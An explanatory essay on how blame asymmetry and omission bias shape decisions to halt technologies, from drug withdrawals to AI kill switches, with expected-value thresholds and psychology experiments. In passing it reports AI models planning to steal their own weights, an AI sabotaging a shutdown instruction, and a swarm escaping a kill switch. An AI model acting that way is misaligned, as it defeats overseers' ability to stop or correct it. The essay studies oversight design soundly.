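# Blame and the decision to halt a technology: omission bias, false alarms and missed disasters, from drug regulation to AI shutdown

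## Two ways to be wrong about halting a technology

Governments and companies sometimes halt a technology because they fear it will do serious harm. A halt is an order or decision that stops a technology or activity, temporarily or permanently. For example, a drug agency takes a medicine off the market, an aviation authority grounds an aircraft, or a laboratory pauses the training of an AI model. The decision-maker usually has incomplete evidence and can err in two ways, by stopping something safe or by letting something dangerous continue. Either mistake harms the public. The decision-maker also faces blame, which may be heavier for one mistake than for the other. If so, a decision-maker who wants to avoid blame will lean away from the mistake that brings more of it, and may halt too early or too late for the public's good.

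The people in charge of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face this problem. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, found no single button or plug for switching off a dangerous system. The strongest systems run across many computers, so companies are experimenting with layers of monitoring and shutdown tools. Even so, a common reply to worries about these systems is that someone could simply switch a dangerous one off, and Scribner quoted President Donald Trump's assurance that we "always have something to stop them".

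Even a perfect off switch works only if somebody decides to use it in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that the off-switch argument assumes people will spot the danger early enough, can find and reach the parts responsible, and can stop those parts without creating a worse hazard. The paper gives one possible sequence as detect, understand, decide, intervene. These steps can overlap, and an automatic limit can act before anyone understands the problem. But where a person still has to choose, the outcome depends partly on what that person stands to lose. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same problem: "who is 'we' and how do we agree to unplug something?"

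Two members of the US Congress announced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would let the secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary could act if, for example, an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if unintended AI conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The secretary would not have to act after such an event, and would still have to guess whether the system was about to do something far worse. On November 26, 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted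 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

People who argue about powers to shut down AI tend to fear opposite mistakes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the measure was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, raises the opposite fear. It argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their own revenue, and that when they saw AI models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they found a reason to dismiss each incident. Both pieces are advocacy, and neither measures how often the mistake it warns about happens.

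### The four outcomes

Strip the decision down to two choices and two states of the world, and four things can happen.

| | The technology would have caused a disaster | The technology was safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | Correct halt: the disaster does not happen | False alarm: the public loses the benefits for nothing |
| **Continue** | Miss: the disaster happens | Correct decision to continue |

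A false alarm means halting a technology that would have done no serious harm, and a miss means letting one run that causes a disaster a halt would have prevented.

Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, give a drug example of each. Their miss is Vioxx, an arthritis medicine that its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew in September 2004 after a trial showed a doubled rate of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an epidemiologist at the US Food and Drug Administration, suggested in a controversial memorandum that its use had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Their false alarm is the late arrival in the United States of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. The delay counts as a false alarm because an agency that keeps a good drug waiting has in effect halted it. One critic, William Wardell, estimated that the delay had caused more than 10,000 deaths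 a year. Carpenter and Ting call that claim plausible but point out that it lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no replication. The example still shows that a false alarm can lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

The drug literature calls these errors type I and type II, terms from statistics. A statistical test starts from a default claim, the null hypothesis; rejecting a true one is a type I error, and keeping a false one is a type II error. Drug regulators keep a new product off the market by default, so approving a bad drug is a type I error (a miss) and rejecting a good one is a type II error (a false alarm). Automatic monitors for AI systems use the opposite default, that the output is safe. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a study of monitors for large language models, the false alarm is therefore the type I error and the missed detection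 is the type II error. Unlike the type numbers, "false alarm" and "miss" mean the same thing in both fields.

An alert is also different from a halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new rules at OpenAI. Automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run immediately. An alert they dismiss in time does not stop the run, so it is not a false alarm in the table's sense, which applies only when staff pause a run that would have done no serious harm.

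### When society should halt

Let *p* be the probability that the technology causes the disaster if nobody halts it. Let *c* be the harm from a false alarm, such as lost sales, untreated patients or delayed research, and let *L* be the harm from a miss. To keep the algebra short, we assume that a halt always prevents the disaster and that a correct decision brings neither harm nor blame.

Continuing does damage only if the technology is dangerous, so its expected loss is *pL*. Halting does damage only if the technology is safe, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c*. Society does better to halt when

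*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

The right-hand side is society's halting threshold, the probability of disaster above which halting is better. If a false alarm costs $10 billion and a miss costs $10 trillion, the threshold is 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%. One miss does as much damage as a thousand false alarms, so society should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

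The rule is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and writers on AI safety already use parts of it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on dangerous AI capabilities should be based on expected harm, at least where the danger is misuse.

Neither assumption matters much when *L* is much larger than *c*. If a halt costs $10 billion even when it is right, the threshold becomes *c*/*L*, which is still 0.1%. A halt might also fail. In Zee News' *'Before a swarm hacks the internet'*, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says a kill switch would probably work on a lot of AIs for now but might soon fail if a swarm had already hacked its way across the internet. If a halt has only an even chance of working, its benefit halves and the threshold roughly doubles, to 0.2%.

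A rise in *c* has a larger effect. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, says in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that as institutions build AI into daily work, cutting off its computing power will also stop legitimate functions, at "enormous" cost. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about organisations that keep the legal authority to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. If dependence raised the cost of a false alarm to $100 billion, the threshold in the example would rise to about 1%, and society would be right to wait for stronger evidence than before.

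### When an official halts

Now replace society's losses with the official's. Let *F* be the blame the official expects for a false alarm and *M* the blame expected for a miss. An official who cares only about keeping expected blame as low as possible compares *pM* with (1 − *p*)*F*, and halts when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Only the ratio of the two matters, so the units can be anything. If *F* = 1 and *M* = 4, the official faces a strong blame asymmetry (a difference between the blame for a false alarm and the blame for a miss). It favours caution, since a miss hurts the official four times as much. The official's threshold is 1/5, or 20%, which is 200 times society's.

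If the chance of disaster is 5%, the expected loss to society is $500 billion from continuing and $9.5 billion from halting. But the official's expected blame is 0.2 for continuing and 0.95 for halting, so the official lets the technology run, which is the right choice on purely selfish grounds.

An official who fears misses more than false alarms can still halt too late, because the official's threshold matches society's only when *M*/*F* equals *L*/*c*. In the example, a miss is a thousand times as costly as a false alarm but only four times as blameworthy. If the disaster is small enough that *L*/*c* falls below 4, the official halts too early instead. The table varies only the size of the disaster, holding *c* at $10 billion and the blame at 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss.

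| Loss from a miss (*L*) | Society's threshold | Official's threshold | The official halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 50% | 20% | too readily |
| $40 billion | 20% | 20% | at the right point |
| $1 trillion | about 1% | 20% | too late |
| $10 trillion | about 0.1% | 20% | far too late |
| $100 trillion | about 0.01% | 20% | far too late |

An official with the same fears in both cases is overcautious about a modest hazard and reckless about an enormous one. So if we found that drug regulators are too slow to approve medicines, we could infer little about whether officials would be too slow to shut down an AI system.

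Holding the official's threshold fixed down the whole column is a simplification, since a worse disaster usually brings more blame. But blame is limited, because an official can lose a post, a reputation and perhaps their liberty, but little more. Losses have no comparable limit. Sienicki and Sienicki consider outcomes up to human extinction, though they decline to put a probability on it. As *L* grows, society's threshold falls towards zero, while the official's stops falling at the level set by the maximum blame. Even if *M* rose to 50 times *F*, the official would wait for a probability of about 2%, twenty times society's figure in the $10 trillion case.

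Society and the official disagree when *p* lies between their two thresholds, and evidence may not move it out of that range. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how far a clean safety test should shift anyone's opinion. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer either once in 1,000 prompts or, if it is a better model, once in 2,000. If it gives only harmless answers to 520 prompts designed to draw out harmful ones, the odds that it is the worse model fall only to 0.77 of what they were. If the worse model would bring about the disaster and the better one would not, an official whose estimate of *p* began at 1% would end near 0.8%, still well above society's threshold of 0.1% and far below the official's own 20%.

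Sharper testing does better, as Kaur illustrates with a procedure that elicits harm in 90% of attempts on a dangerous model and 10% of attempts on an acceptable one. If two attempts in a row elicited no harm, the same 1% probability that the model is dangerous would fall to about 0.01%, low enough for society to continue in good conscience.

The figures for *c*, *L*, *F* and *M* here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the blame for shutting down a frontier AI system. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting, can raise *F* relative to *M*. Hindsight can raise *M* after a disaster, and *M* shrinks if many people share the responsibility or if nobody survives to assign blame.

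Blame is also only one of several motives. Revenue can hold a company back from a halt that no one would criticise. Conscience can favour a halt: Coxon, who left the industry in protest, nonetheless believes that the people running the AI laboratories sincerely want to slow down. Concern for the public also lowers the threshold for halting. Suppose the official in the example counts every $1 trillion of public loss as heavily as the blame for one false alarm. The threshold then drops from 20% to about 7%, and it keeps falling as the possible disaster grows, unlike the threshold of someone who minds only blame. At $10 trillion it is still nearly 70 times too high.

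## Omission bias: why harm by acting is judged more harshly

If the public sees halting a technology as an act and letting it run as an omission, omission bias gives an official who wants to avoid blame a reason to wait for stronger evidence before halting it. How much stronger depends on the size of the bias and on whether the public is as lenient about omissions by someone whose job is to step in.

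### The vaccination problem

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent every case, but its side effects would kill some children who might not otherwise have died. The students stated the highest death rate from side effects that the government should accept in a compulsory vaccination programme. A table showed them the net number of lives saved at each rate from 0 to 9 per 10,000.

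Someone who only wanted fewer children to die would accept up to 9 vaccine deaths per 10,000 children, since the disease would kill 10. Only 9% of the students set their limit that high. Another 57% set it between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no vaccine deaths at all, which implies that they would rather let 10 children die from the disease than 1 from the vaccine.

Some students thought the government had no right to compel anyone, which could produce low answers without any bias against acting. But Ritov and Baron also asked about an equally compulsory programme in which the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. In that version, 47% accepted the maximum rate. Compulsion was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. Students objected to a vaccine that would kill children who would otherwise have lived. Price had little effect,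 as only 7 of the 53 students changed their answer when it rose from $2 to $10 per child.

Ritov and Baron think the reluctance to cause harm by acting is an error. Suppose an official must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, with the victims chosen at random from the population. Each person is twice as likely to die if the official does nothing, so each would want the official to act. The official might feel more regret after killing than after standing by, but Ritov and Baron reply that letting more people die to avoid that regret is a kind of selfishness. Philosophers who defend the distinction between killing and letting die usually appeal to intuitions about particular cases, and Ritov and Baron object that those intuitions are what is in dispute. That objection will not persuade anyone who thinks such intuitions are the best evidence in ethics.

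Missing information made people even more reluctant to vaccinate. In another experiment, with 28 students, some versions of the problem said that 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to death from the vaccine, and that no test could identify them in time. The overall risk stayed the same, yet willingness to vaccinate fell. Mentioning a similar risk group for the disease had no effect. Ritov and Baron explain that people want to find out the missing fact before they act, even when they cannot. By analogy, an official might hesitate to halt an AI system because nobody knows which hospitals depend on it, while equal ignorance about the system's dangers would do little to make the official act sooner.

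Manufacturers of real vaccines faced a similar asymmetry in court. The whooping cough vaccine of the 1980s caused a serious neurological injury in about 1 dose in 310,000, far less damage than the disease had once done to infants. Even so, Ritov and Baron report that in 1987 its only American manufacturer was setting aside 70% of the price to cover lawsuits. Courts also held the producer of the oral polio vaccine liable for the polio cases it occasionally caused, but nobody had sued the producer of the injected vaccine, which sometimes fails to prevent the disease. Ritov and Baron describe the oral vaccine as safer overall.

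### Blame for acts and omissions

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked people to judge someone else's behavior, rather than say what they would choose themselves, as in the vaccination problem. In one of their stories, John, a club tennis player, is about to play Ivan Lendl in a final and knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins.

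Of the 57 students who rated John's immorality, 65% judged the silence less bad than the recommendation, and only one person judged it worse. Students also rated a witness, Ellen, who wants to protect a neighbour after a car accident and either lies to the police or says nothing. Here 68% thought the silence less bad, and nobody thought it worse. Among students who drew the distinction, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale. When students imagined themselves as jurors in a lawsuit against John, 34 wanted him to pay more for the recommendation, and none wanted him to pay more for the silence.

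Spranca and colleagues showed each student all the endings side by side to make clear that John's intentions were the same throughout. This layout might itself prompt people to look for a difference. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment with 313 online participants, each of whom read only one ending per story. They preregistered the replication, publishing their plan before collecting any data.

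The replication also found the bias. Participants rated the harmful act as more immoral than the omission by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story. They also awarded the victim more compensation when the harm came from an act, by 0.53 and 0.40 standard deviations. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the original study.

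With no second ending to compare, though, participants also inferred a stronger intention to harm from the act, by 0.28 standard deviations in one story and 0.58 in the other. It is reasonable to blame someone more for intending more harm, so part of the gap in blame may not be a bias. Spranca and colleagues had already tried to remove this difference in intention in a follow-up with 36 students, in which John is just about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of the 33 students who agreed that John's intention was the same either way, 10 still thought recommending the dressing was more immoral than saying nothing, and none thought it was less immoral. A smaller share showed the bias than in the original experiment, but Spranca and colleagues had also changed the question format, so equal intention may not be the whole reason.

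Yeung, Yay and Feldman, in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), pooled 49 effects from 21 samples. The average effect was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen person judging the act will be harsher than a randomly chosen person judging the omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 54% to 71%. The analysis found some signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, but the effect survived most corrections for it.

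Omission bias was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in people's own decisions. An official might therefore feel little reluctance to act but still have good reason to expect harsher criticism for acting than for failing to act.

### Why acts attract more blame

The simplest explanation is that people see an act as more of a cause than an omission. John's recommendation seems to cause the stomach ache, but if he says nothing, the obvious cause is Lendl's own order. Of the 26 students who showed the bias in the tennis story and answered clearly about causes, 22 said they judged John more harshly when he spoke because he played a larger part in causing the harm.

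People also seem to consider what would have happened if the person had not been there. Spranca and colleagues described a soldier who wants to miss a radio order for a difficult mission. In one version, he leaves an antenna pointing the wrong way. In the other, his body is blocking the signal and he stays where he is. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 people thought blocking the signal was worse, and none thought it was better. An official who lets a technology run can offer the same excuse as the soldier with the misdirected antenna, since the technology would have run without the official there. Spranca and colleagues think this is a bad excuse, because the official was there and knew.

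Jamison and colleagues found only a small difference in judged causation, 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations. But they asked whether the culprit understood that the behaviour would affect the victim, which is closer to a question about knowledge than about causation, so the replication is a weak test of this explanation.

Another explanation is that rules against harmful acts are easier to enforce than rules against omissions. If someone drops litter on a beach, perhaps fifty others fail to pick it up. Punishing the one who dropped it takes less effort than punishing the fifty, so communities tend to make rules against harmful acts, and people come to see the act as the offence.

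A laboratory game with 210 players, in groups of five, tested whether people follow this logic when they punish. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units of game currency at a cost of 120 to a victim. Two others could press green buttons to restore the victim's money, at a combined cost of 40 units. If nobody did, a bystander proposed fines for the red presser and the two who had held back, and the victim accepted or rejected them. A substantial minority of players wanted to punish the act more than the omissions. The experimenters then reversed the numbers, so that the harm took two acts and one omission. Players shifted their fines slightly towards whichever side had fewer culprits, but this shift was much smaller than the general preference for punishing acts. Those who thought it equally fair to punish either side were the most likely to shift. People seem to apply a rule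 against harmful acts without working out each time whether it is the easiest one to enforce.

### Choosing the omission to avoid blame

People may choose omissions because they expect less blame for them. Another game, which 225 people played online for real money, tested this.

1. One player, the owner, received a dollar.
2. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 cents or 90 cents of it.
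3. If the taker let the clock run out, a computer program destroyed 15 cents and gave the taker the other 85, leaving the owner with nothing.
4. In half of the experiment, a third player with no stake in the matter could then deduct up to 30 cents from the taker, at no personal cost.

Letting the clock run out leaves both players worse off than if the taker takes 90 cents, since the taker gets 5 cents less and the owner loses the last 10. Yet 28% of takers did it when nobody could punish them, and 51% when somebody could. Some of the 28% may have been slow, but slowness does not explain why the share nearly doubled when punishment was possible.

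The takers had guessed correctly. Third parties deducted an average of 20.8 cents from those who took 90 cents and 14.4 cents from those who let the clock run out. After these deductions, takers who did nothing kept an average of 70.6 cents and those who acted kept 69.2. Doing nothing paid slightly better, although it left the pair with less money overall.

The experimenters then made the same 85-cent outcome available only as a deliberate choice. Third parties punished it more heavily than taking 90 cents, at 29.9 cents compared with 18.7. Their earlier leniency had depended on how the taker got the money, not on the result. A second version of the game, which added the option of an even split, gave a similar pattern, and the threat of punishment raised the share of takers who let the clock run out from 21% to 49%. The sums were tiny and each version had fewer than a hundred takers, so the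 exact percentages deserve little weight.

An official who fears blame can use the same strategy by letting a review drag on or asking for more tests until it is too late for a halt. Even without omission bias, such an official will knowingly choose the worse outcome if they expect the public to have that bias.

The owners, who lost the money, rated the two selfish choices about equally wrong (4.4 for letting the clock run out and 4.6 for taking 90 cents, on a seven-point scale). Only the third parties saw a clear difference. This could matter for a very large disaster, because the leniency toward an official who did nothing seems to come from bystanders, and a disaster that hurts most of the public leaves few bystanders. But a few dozen people who lost a dollar are weak evidence of how a country would judge a much larger loss.

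### When the bias weakens or reverses

In most of Spranca and colleagues' experiments, most participants drew no distinction between acts and omissions. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed whether the vaccination studies showed a general bias. According to Jamison and colleagues, part of the criticism was that people find it hard to make trade-offs using tables of probabilities, and that a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be a better test. The tennis and accident stories avoid this problem because they contain no probabilities.

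Prentice and Koehler (2003), in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, raised a different doubt. A bias against acts may really be a bias against whatever is unusual, because acting usually disturbs the normal state of affairs more than not acting does. They separated the two in two experiments with hundreds of mock jurors, about a doctor in a malpractice case and a stockbroker whose client lost money. Jurors blamed and punished the defendant more for choosing an unconventional treatment or portfolio, and it made essentially no difference whether the choice had involved acting or holding back.

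Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data. They found a normality bias too, but it was small and could not account for the omission bias. They concluded that the important distinction was largely between causing harm directly and indirectly, rather than between acting and not acting.

The two accounts have different implications for a halt. If people blame unusual acts more, an official who halts a technology will be blamed less when halting is routine. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts would then protect the person who pauses a training run from blame, because it makes pausing the normal response. If people blame direct causes more, the vaccination problem may overstate the blame for a false alarm. In that problem the vaccine itself kills the child, whereas a halt seldom kills anyone directly, since patients who lose a withdrawn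 drug die of their disease.

Some people have the opposite bias, toward action. A few of Spranca and colleagues' subjects said it was better to do something than to wait for an epidemic to pass, and the researchers suspected that this intuition might prevail wherever people expect action. Baron and Ritov also found subjects with an action bias, but argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority have it. That seems right for blame, since a vocal minority can end an official's career.

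Judgments of acts and omissions also depend on what people learn afterwards. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, described a manager deciding whether to change a production process. Subjects thought better of changing it than of leaving it alone if they did not know the outcome or knew that the change had improved matters. Once the manager learned that the rejected option would have done even better, they thought worse of the change. People who halt a technology often never learn what would have happened otherwise, which on this evidence protects them from harsher judgment. They lose that protection if a rival runs a similar system without trouble.

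An earlier bad result can reverse the usual pattern of regret, so that people regret a failure to act more than an act that fails. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) called this the inaction effect. A football coach who loses heavily, fields the same team and loses again would regret the second loss more than one who changed the team and lost. On this pattern, an official who let a technology run after its first accident would feel more regret after a second. But regret is an uncertain guide to blame. In the tennis and accident stories, Jamison and colleagues found that participants expected the person who had kept quiet to feel more regret, even though they blamed that person less.

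### People whose job is to prevent harm

John and Ellen had no official duties, but a regulator does, and the evidence on whether such duties change omission bias is mixed. Ritov and Baron, citing one of their earlier experiments, wrote that people are instead biased against omissions when the decision-maker is in a position of responsibility. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* also found some sign that a role's responsibilities alter the effect, but the result was inconclusive because there were so few studies.

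Spranca and colleagues found no such reversal. They asked 48 people to consider an infection that could cause permanent brain damage, and a treatment that prevented the infection but could cause the same damage itself. In some versions the risk of damage was 20% without treatment and 15% with it, and in others these figures were swapped. People rated both options from −100 to 100 while imagining themselves as a doctor, as the patient and as a public health official choosing for many patients.

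When people took the role of the official, they rated the more dangerous option −38 on average if it meant doing nothing and −68 if it meant treating. The overall preference for inaction was larger in this role than in the doctor's or the patient's, though the differences between roles could have been due to chance. In 13% of cases people preferred the more dangerous inaction to the safer treatment, and one explained that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". They preferred a more dangerous treatment to safer inaction in only 2% of cases.

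These ratings give a rough idea of how much omission bias could move an official's halting threshold. The worse option scored about 1.8 times as badly when it was an act. If blame follows the same pattern, which is a guess, omission bias multiplies the blame for a false alarm by 1.8. For the earlier official, who expected a miss to bring four times the blame of a false alarm, the threshold would rise from 1/5 to 1.8/5.8, or from 20% to about 31%. For a disaster costing $40 billion, where 20% was right for society, the bias would make the official too slow to halt. For a disaster costing $10 trillion, it would raise the official's threshold from 200 times society's to about 310 times, though most of that gap exists without omission bias.

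The disagreement about roles may depend on what people think the role requires. Criminal law usually punishes harmful omissions only in narrow circumstances, often when the person had a particular relationship to the victim, such as parent to child. Several students who condemned Ellen's silence as strongly as a lie said that she had a duty to tell the truth. Spranca and colleagues' health official had a title, but the story mentioned no duty to treat. If a clear duty is what removes the leniency, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which permits a shutdown but never requires one, leaves more room to excuse inaction than a mandatory trigger would. Nobody has tested this on working regulators, and the people in these experiments were mostly students, mock jurors and online volunteers.

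### Omission bias in language models

Officials who consult a language model may get advice with the same slant. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested models for it by giving them two versions of each moral dilemma. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to put it down. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver should stop the friend. Answering yes and then no is consistent with wanting to end the deer's suffering, and answering no and then yes is consistent with opposing the killing. Answering no both times means the driver never intervenes, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias.

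Across 218 dilemmas, the rate of double refusals in eight models ranged from 6% to 55% and averaged 30%. The larger model in each family had a lower rate. For Meta's Llama 3.1, it was 49% in the small version and 11% in the large one. Five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, ranged from 6% to 25%. These figures probably overstate how often the bias appears in ordinary use, because the study kept only dilemmas on which ethical theories disagreed. On a random selection of dilemmas, the first eight models averaged 17%. Lee and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

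A low rate of double refusals does not always mean consistent judgment. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate among the first eight models, but it answered yes to both versions 23% of the time, which is an action bias. Lee and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did, and found a stronger omission bias in language models than in humans, but they used only 13 pairs of stories.

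The rate of double refusals depends heavily on the prompt. When Lee and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before answering, the average rate fell from 30% to 14%, though double yeses rose from 6% to 14%. Telling a model to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate of double refusals to 40%, possibly because the model went on to justify its first cautious answer. An official can check a model for this problem by asking it, in separate conversations, whether to pause a running system and whether to cancel a pause that is about to begin. If the model advises against both, its advice depends on the default and gives no reason to think the system is safe.

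## Which choice is the omission once a technology is running

Approving a technology can change which choice counts as the omission. While a drug agency is considering a medicine, refusing it leaves patients with the treatments they already have. Once pharmacies are selling it, someone has to order its removal, so stopping sales becomes the act and letting them continue becomes the omission. The same is true of an AI system before and after its release.

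People may call a choice an omission because it requires no action (bodily inaction), because it keeps things as they are (the status quo), or because no one has to sign for it, so no document names the person who made it. An official's choice to ignore a worrying memo about an AI system fits all three descriptions, because the official does nothing, the system keeps running and nobody signs anything. But if the system's licence is about to expire, doing nothing and signing nothing will stop the system, while keeping it running will take an act and a signature.

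### Inaction and the status quo

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs, whether or not keeping it requires action. In most studies it is indistinguishable from omission bias, because the present state usually continues if nobody acts. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two with stories in which a change goes ahead unless somebody objects.

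In one story, four investors each miss out on $1,200. Paul does nothing and keeps his shares, George switches his, Frank lets his manager switch his, and Henry objects to a switch and keeps his. Twenty students ranked the four by how bad each investor would feel, and on average they ranked Henry as feeling worst, although his holdings never changed. Across five such stories, 14 students usually thought the person who objected to a change would feel worse than the person who accepted one, and 4 usually thought the reverse.

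Fifty students then chose between pairs of options, such as two student loans or two insurance policies. Ritov and Baron varied which option was already in place and, separately, which one would take effect if the student did nothing. Changing which option required no action altered the student's choice in about a quarter of comparisons, and 72% of those changes favoured the option that needed no action. Varying the status quo altered choices about as often, but only 51% of the changes favoured the status quo, about what chance would produce.

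In one experiment, 25 students chose between two options and later heard that one was about to replace the other unless they objected. They let the replacement go ahead 27% of the time when it was the option they had liked less, and blocked it 10% of the time when it was the option they had liked more. This suggests that an official would find it easier to let a scheduled pause begin than to order one, though both change the status quo.

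However, the choices were trivial, and Ritov and Baron had adjusted the options beforehand to be about equally attractive, so a small influence could change a student's choice. An official who thinks a halt would be a serious mistake will not let it happen just because cancelling it requires a signature.

Even in versions where students had to press a key for either option, 62% of the changed choices favoured the one already in place. This complicates Ritov and Baron's suggested remedy of requiring a decision either way. An official who must sign either to continue or to halt can no longer choose by doing nothing, but may still lean towards continuing.

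Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always judged an act worse than an omission when both led to the worse result. When both led to the better result, the gap shrank or reversed. An official might therefore earn a lot of credit for a halt that visibly prevented a disaster, but the public seldom sees what a halt prevented.

### A risky drug, on and off the market

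Officials usually have to justify their decisions to someone. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. They varied whether people felt accountable for the decision, whether the drug was already on sale, and the drug's expected risks and benefits.

People accepted the drug more readily when its side effects were less likely and its benefits greater. But they tolerated less risk from a drug that was not yet on sale than from one that was, particularly if they had to answer for the decision. Accountable people who faced an unsold drug of moderate or high risk were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill. They also reasoned about the problem in more complex ways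 than the others did, so they were not being thoughtless.

Tetlock and Boettger explain this with two tendencies that strengthen each other. People give losses more weight than equal gains, and people who must answer for a decision want to avoid blame. Both make people reluctant to accept a change that would impose losses on an identifiable group.

If people accept more risk from a drug that is already on sale, officials may tolerate dangers in a running AI system that would have stopped them from approving it. It is less clear whether accountability would also make them slow to halt it, because people delayed and passed the buck over the drug that was off the market. The theory predicts that accountability would slow a halt, since a halt can also create identifiable victims, such as the patients of a hospital that loses its diagnostic system, but these results do not show that it does.

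The effect of delay depends on what happens if no one decides. An unapproved drug stays away from patients until a regulator approves it, but a running AI system keeps running until someone halts it or its licence expires. A nervous official who delays could therefore miss a disaster if the licence is open-ended and cause a false alarm if it is about to expire.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Tetlock and Boettger hesitate to call such choices biased, because a choice that looks irrational in one ethical framework can look reasonable in another. Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, but they rarely base that distinction on whether a person moves their body.

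In essays from 1967 onwards, Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's part in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. On her account, a person does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going, and allows harm by failing to interrupt it or by removing an obstacle that was holding it back. Someone who unplugs a machine may therefore only be allowing harm, even though unplugging it is an action.

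Foot's account seems too lenient on people who remove obstacles, since an enemy who switches off a patient's ventilator surely kills the patient. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), asks who was supplying the protection and whether it still depended on that person's effort. A boy who takes his finger out of a leaking dyke allows the flood, because only his effort was holding it back. A worker who seals a cracked pipe and removes the seal a year later does harm, because the seal was holding without further effort from him. Fiona Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), relies on ownership instead. Roughly, removing a barrier counts as doing harm unless the barrier depends on something that belongs to the person who removes it.

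Doctors face a similar question when they stop a treatment, which many find harder than not starting it. A US presidential commission on medical ethics argued in *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983) that the difference between withdrawing and withholding has no moral weight in itself. It also warned that a doctor who felt unable to stop a treatment might never try it. In 1993, Britain's highest court held that doctors who stopped feeding Tony Bland, a permanently unconscious man, would be omitting to treat him. Lord Goff, one of the judges, said that an intruder who maliciously switched off a life-support machine would, by contrast, be acting. Daniel Sulmasy and Jeremy Sugarman argued in 1994 that withholding and withdrawing are not always equivalent, because patients already on a treatment have a claim to continue it that new patients lack.

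Israel's Dying Patient Act of 2005 forbids doctors to withdraw continuous treatment, such as ventilation, but lets them decline to renew treatment given in cycles. The law therefore provided for timers on ventilators, which would turn ventilation into a cyclical treatment. A commission that sees no moral difference between withdrawing treatment and not renewing it would call the timer a formality, but the timer could determine whether a doctor who does see a difference respects the patient's wish to die.

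Under these accounts, companies and officials have different excuses. If a company halts its own AI model over a false alarm, McMahan and Woollard would probably say that it has only allowed the harm to users, because it withdrew its own service. An official who orders the halt takes away something the company was supplying, which looks more like doing harm. If nobody halts the system and a disaster follows, the company has kept a harmful sequence going, which Foot counts as doing harm, while the official has only failed to interrupt it.

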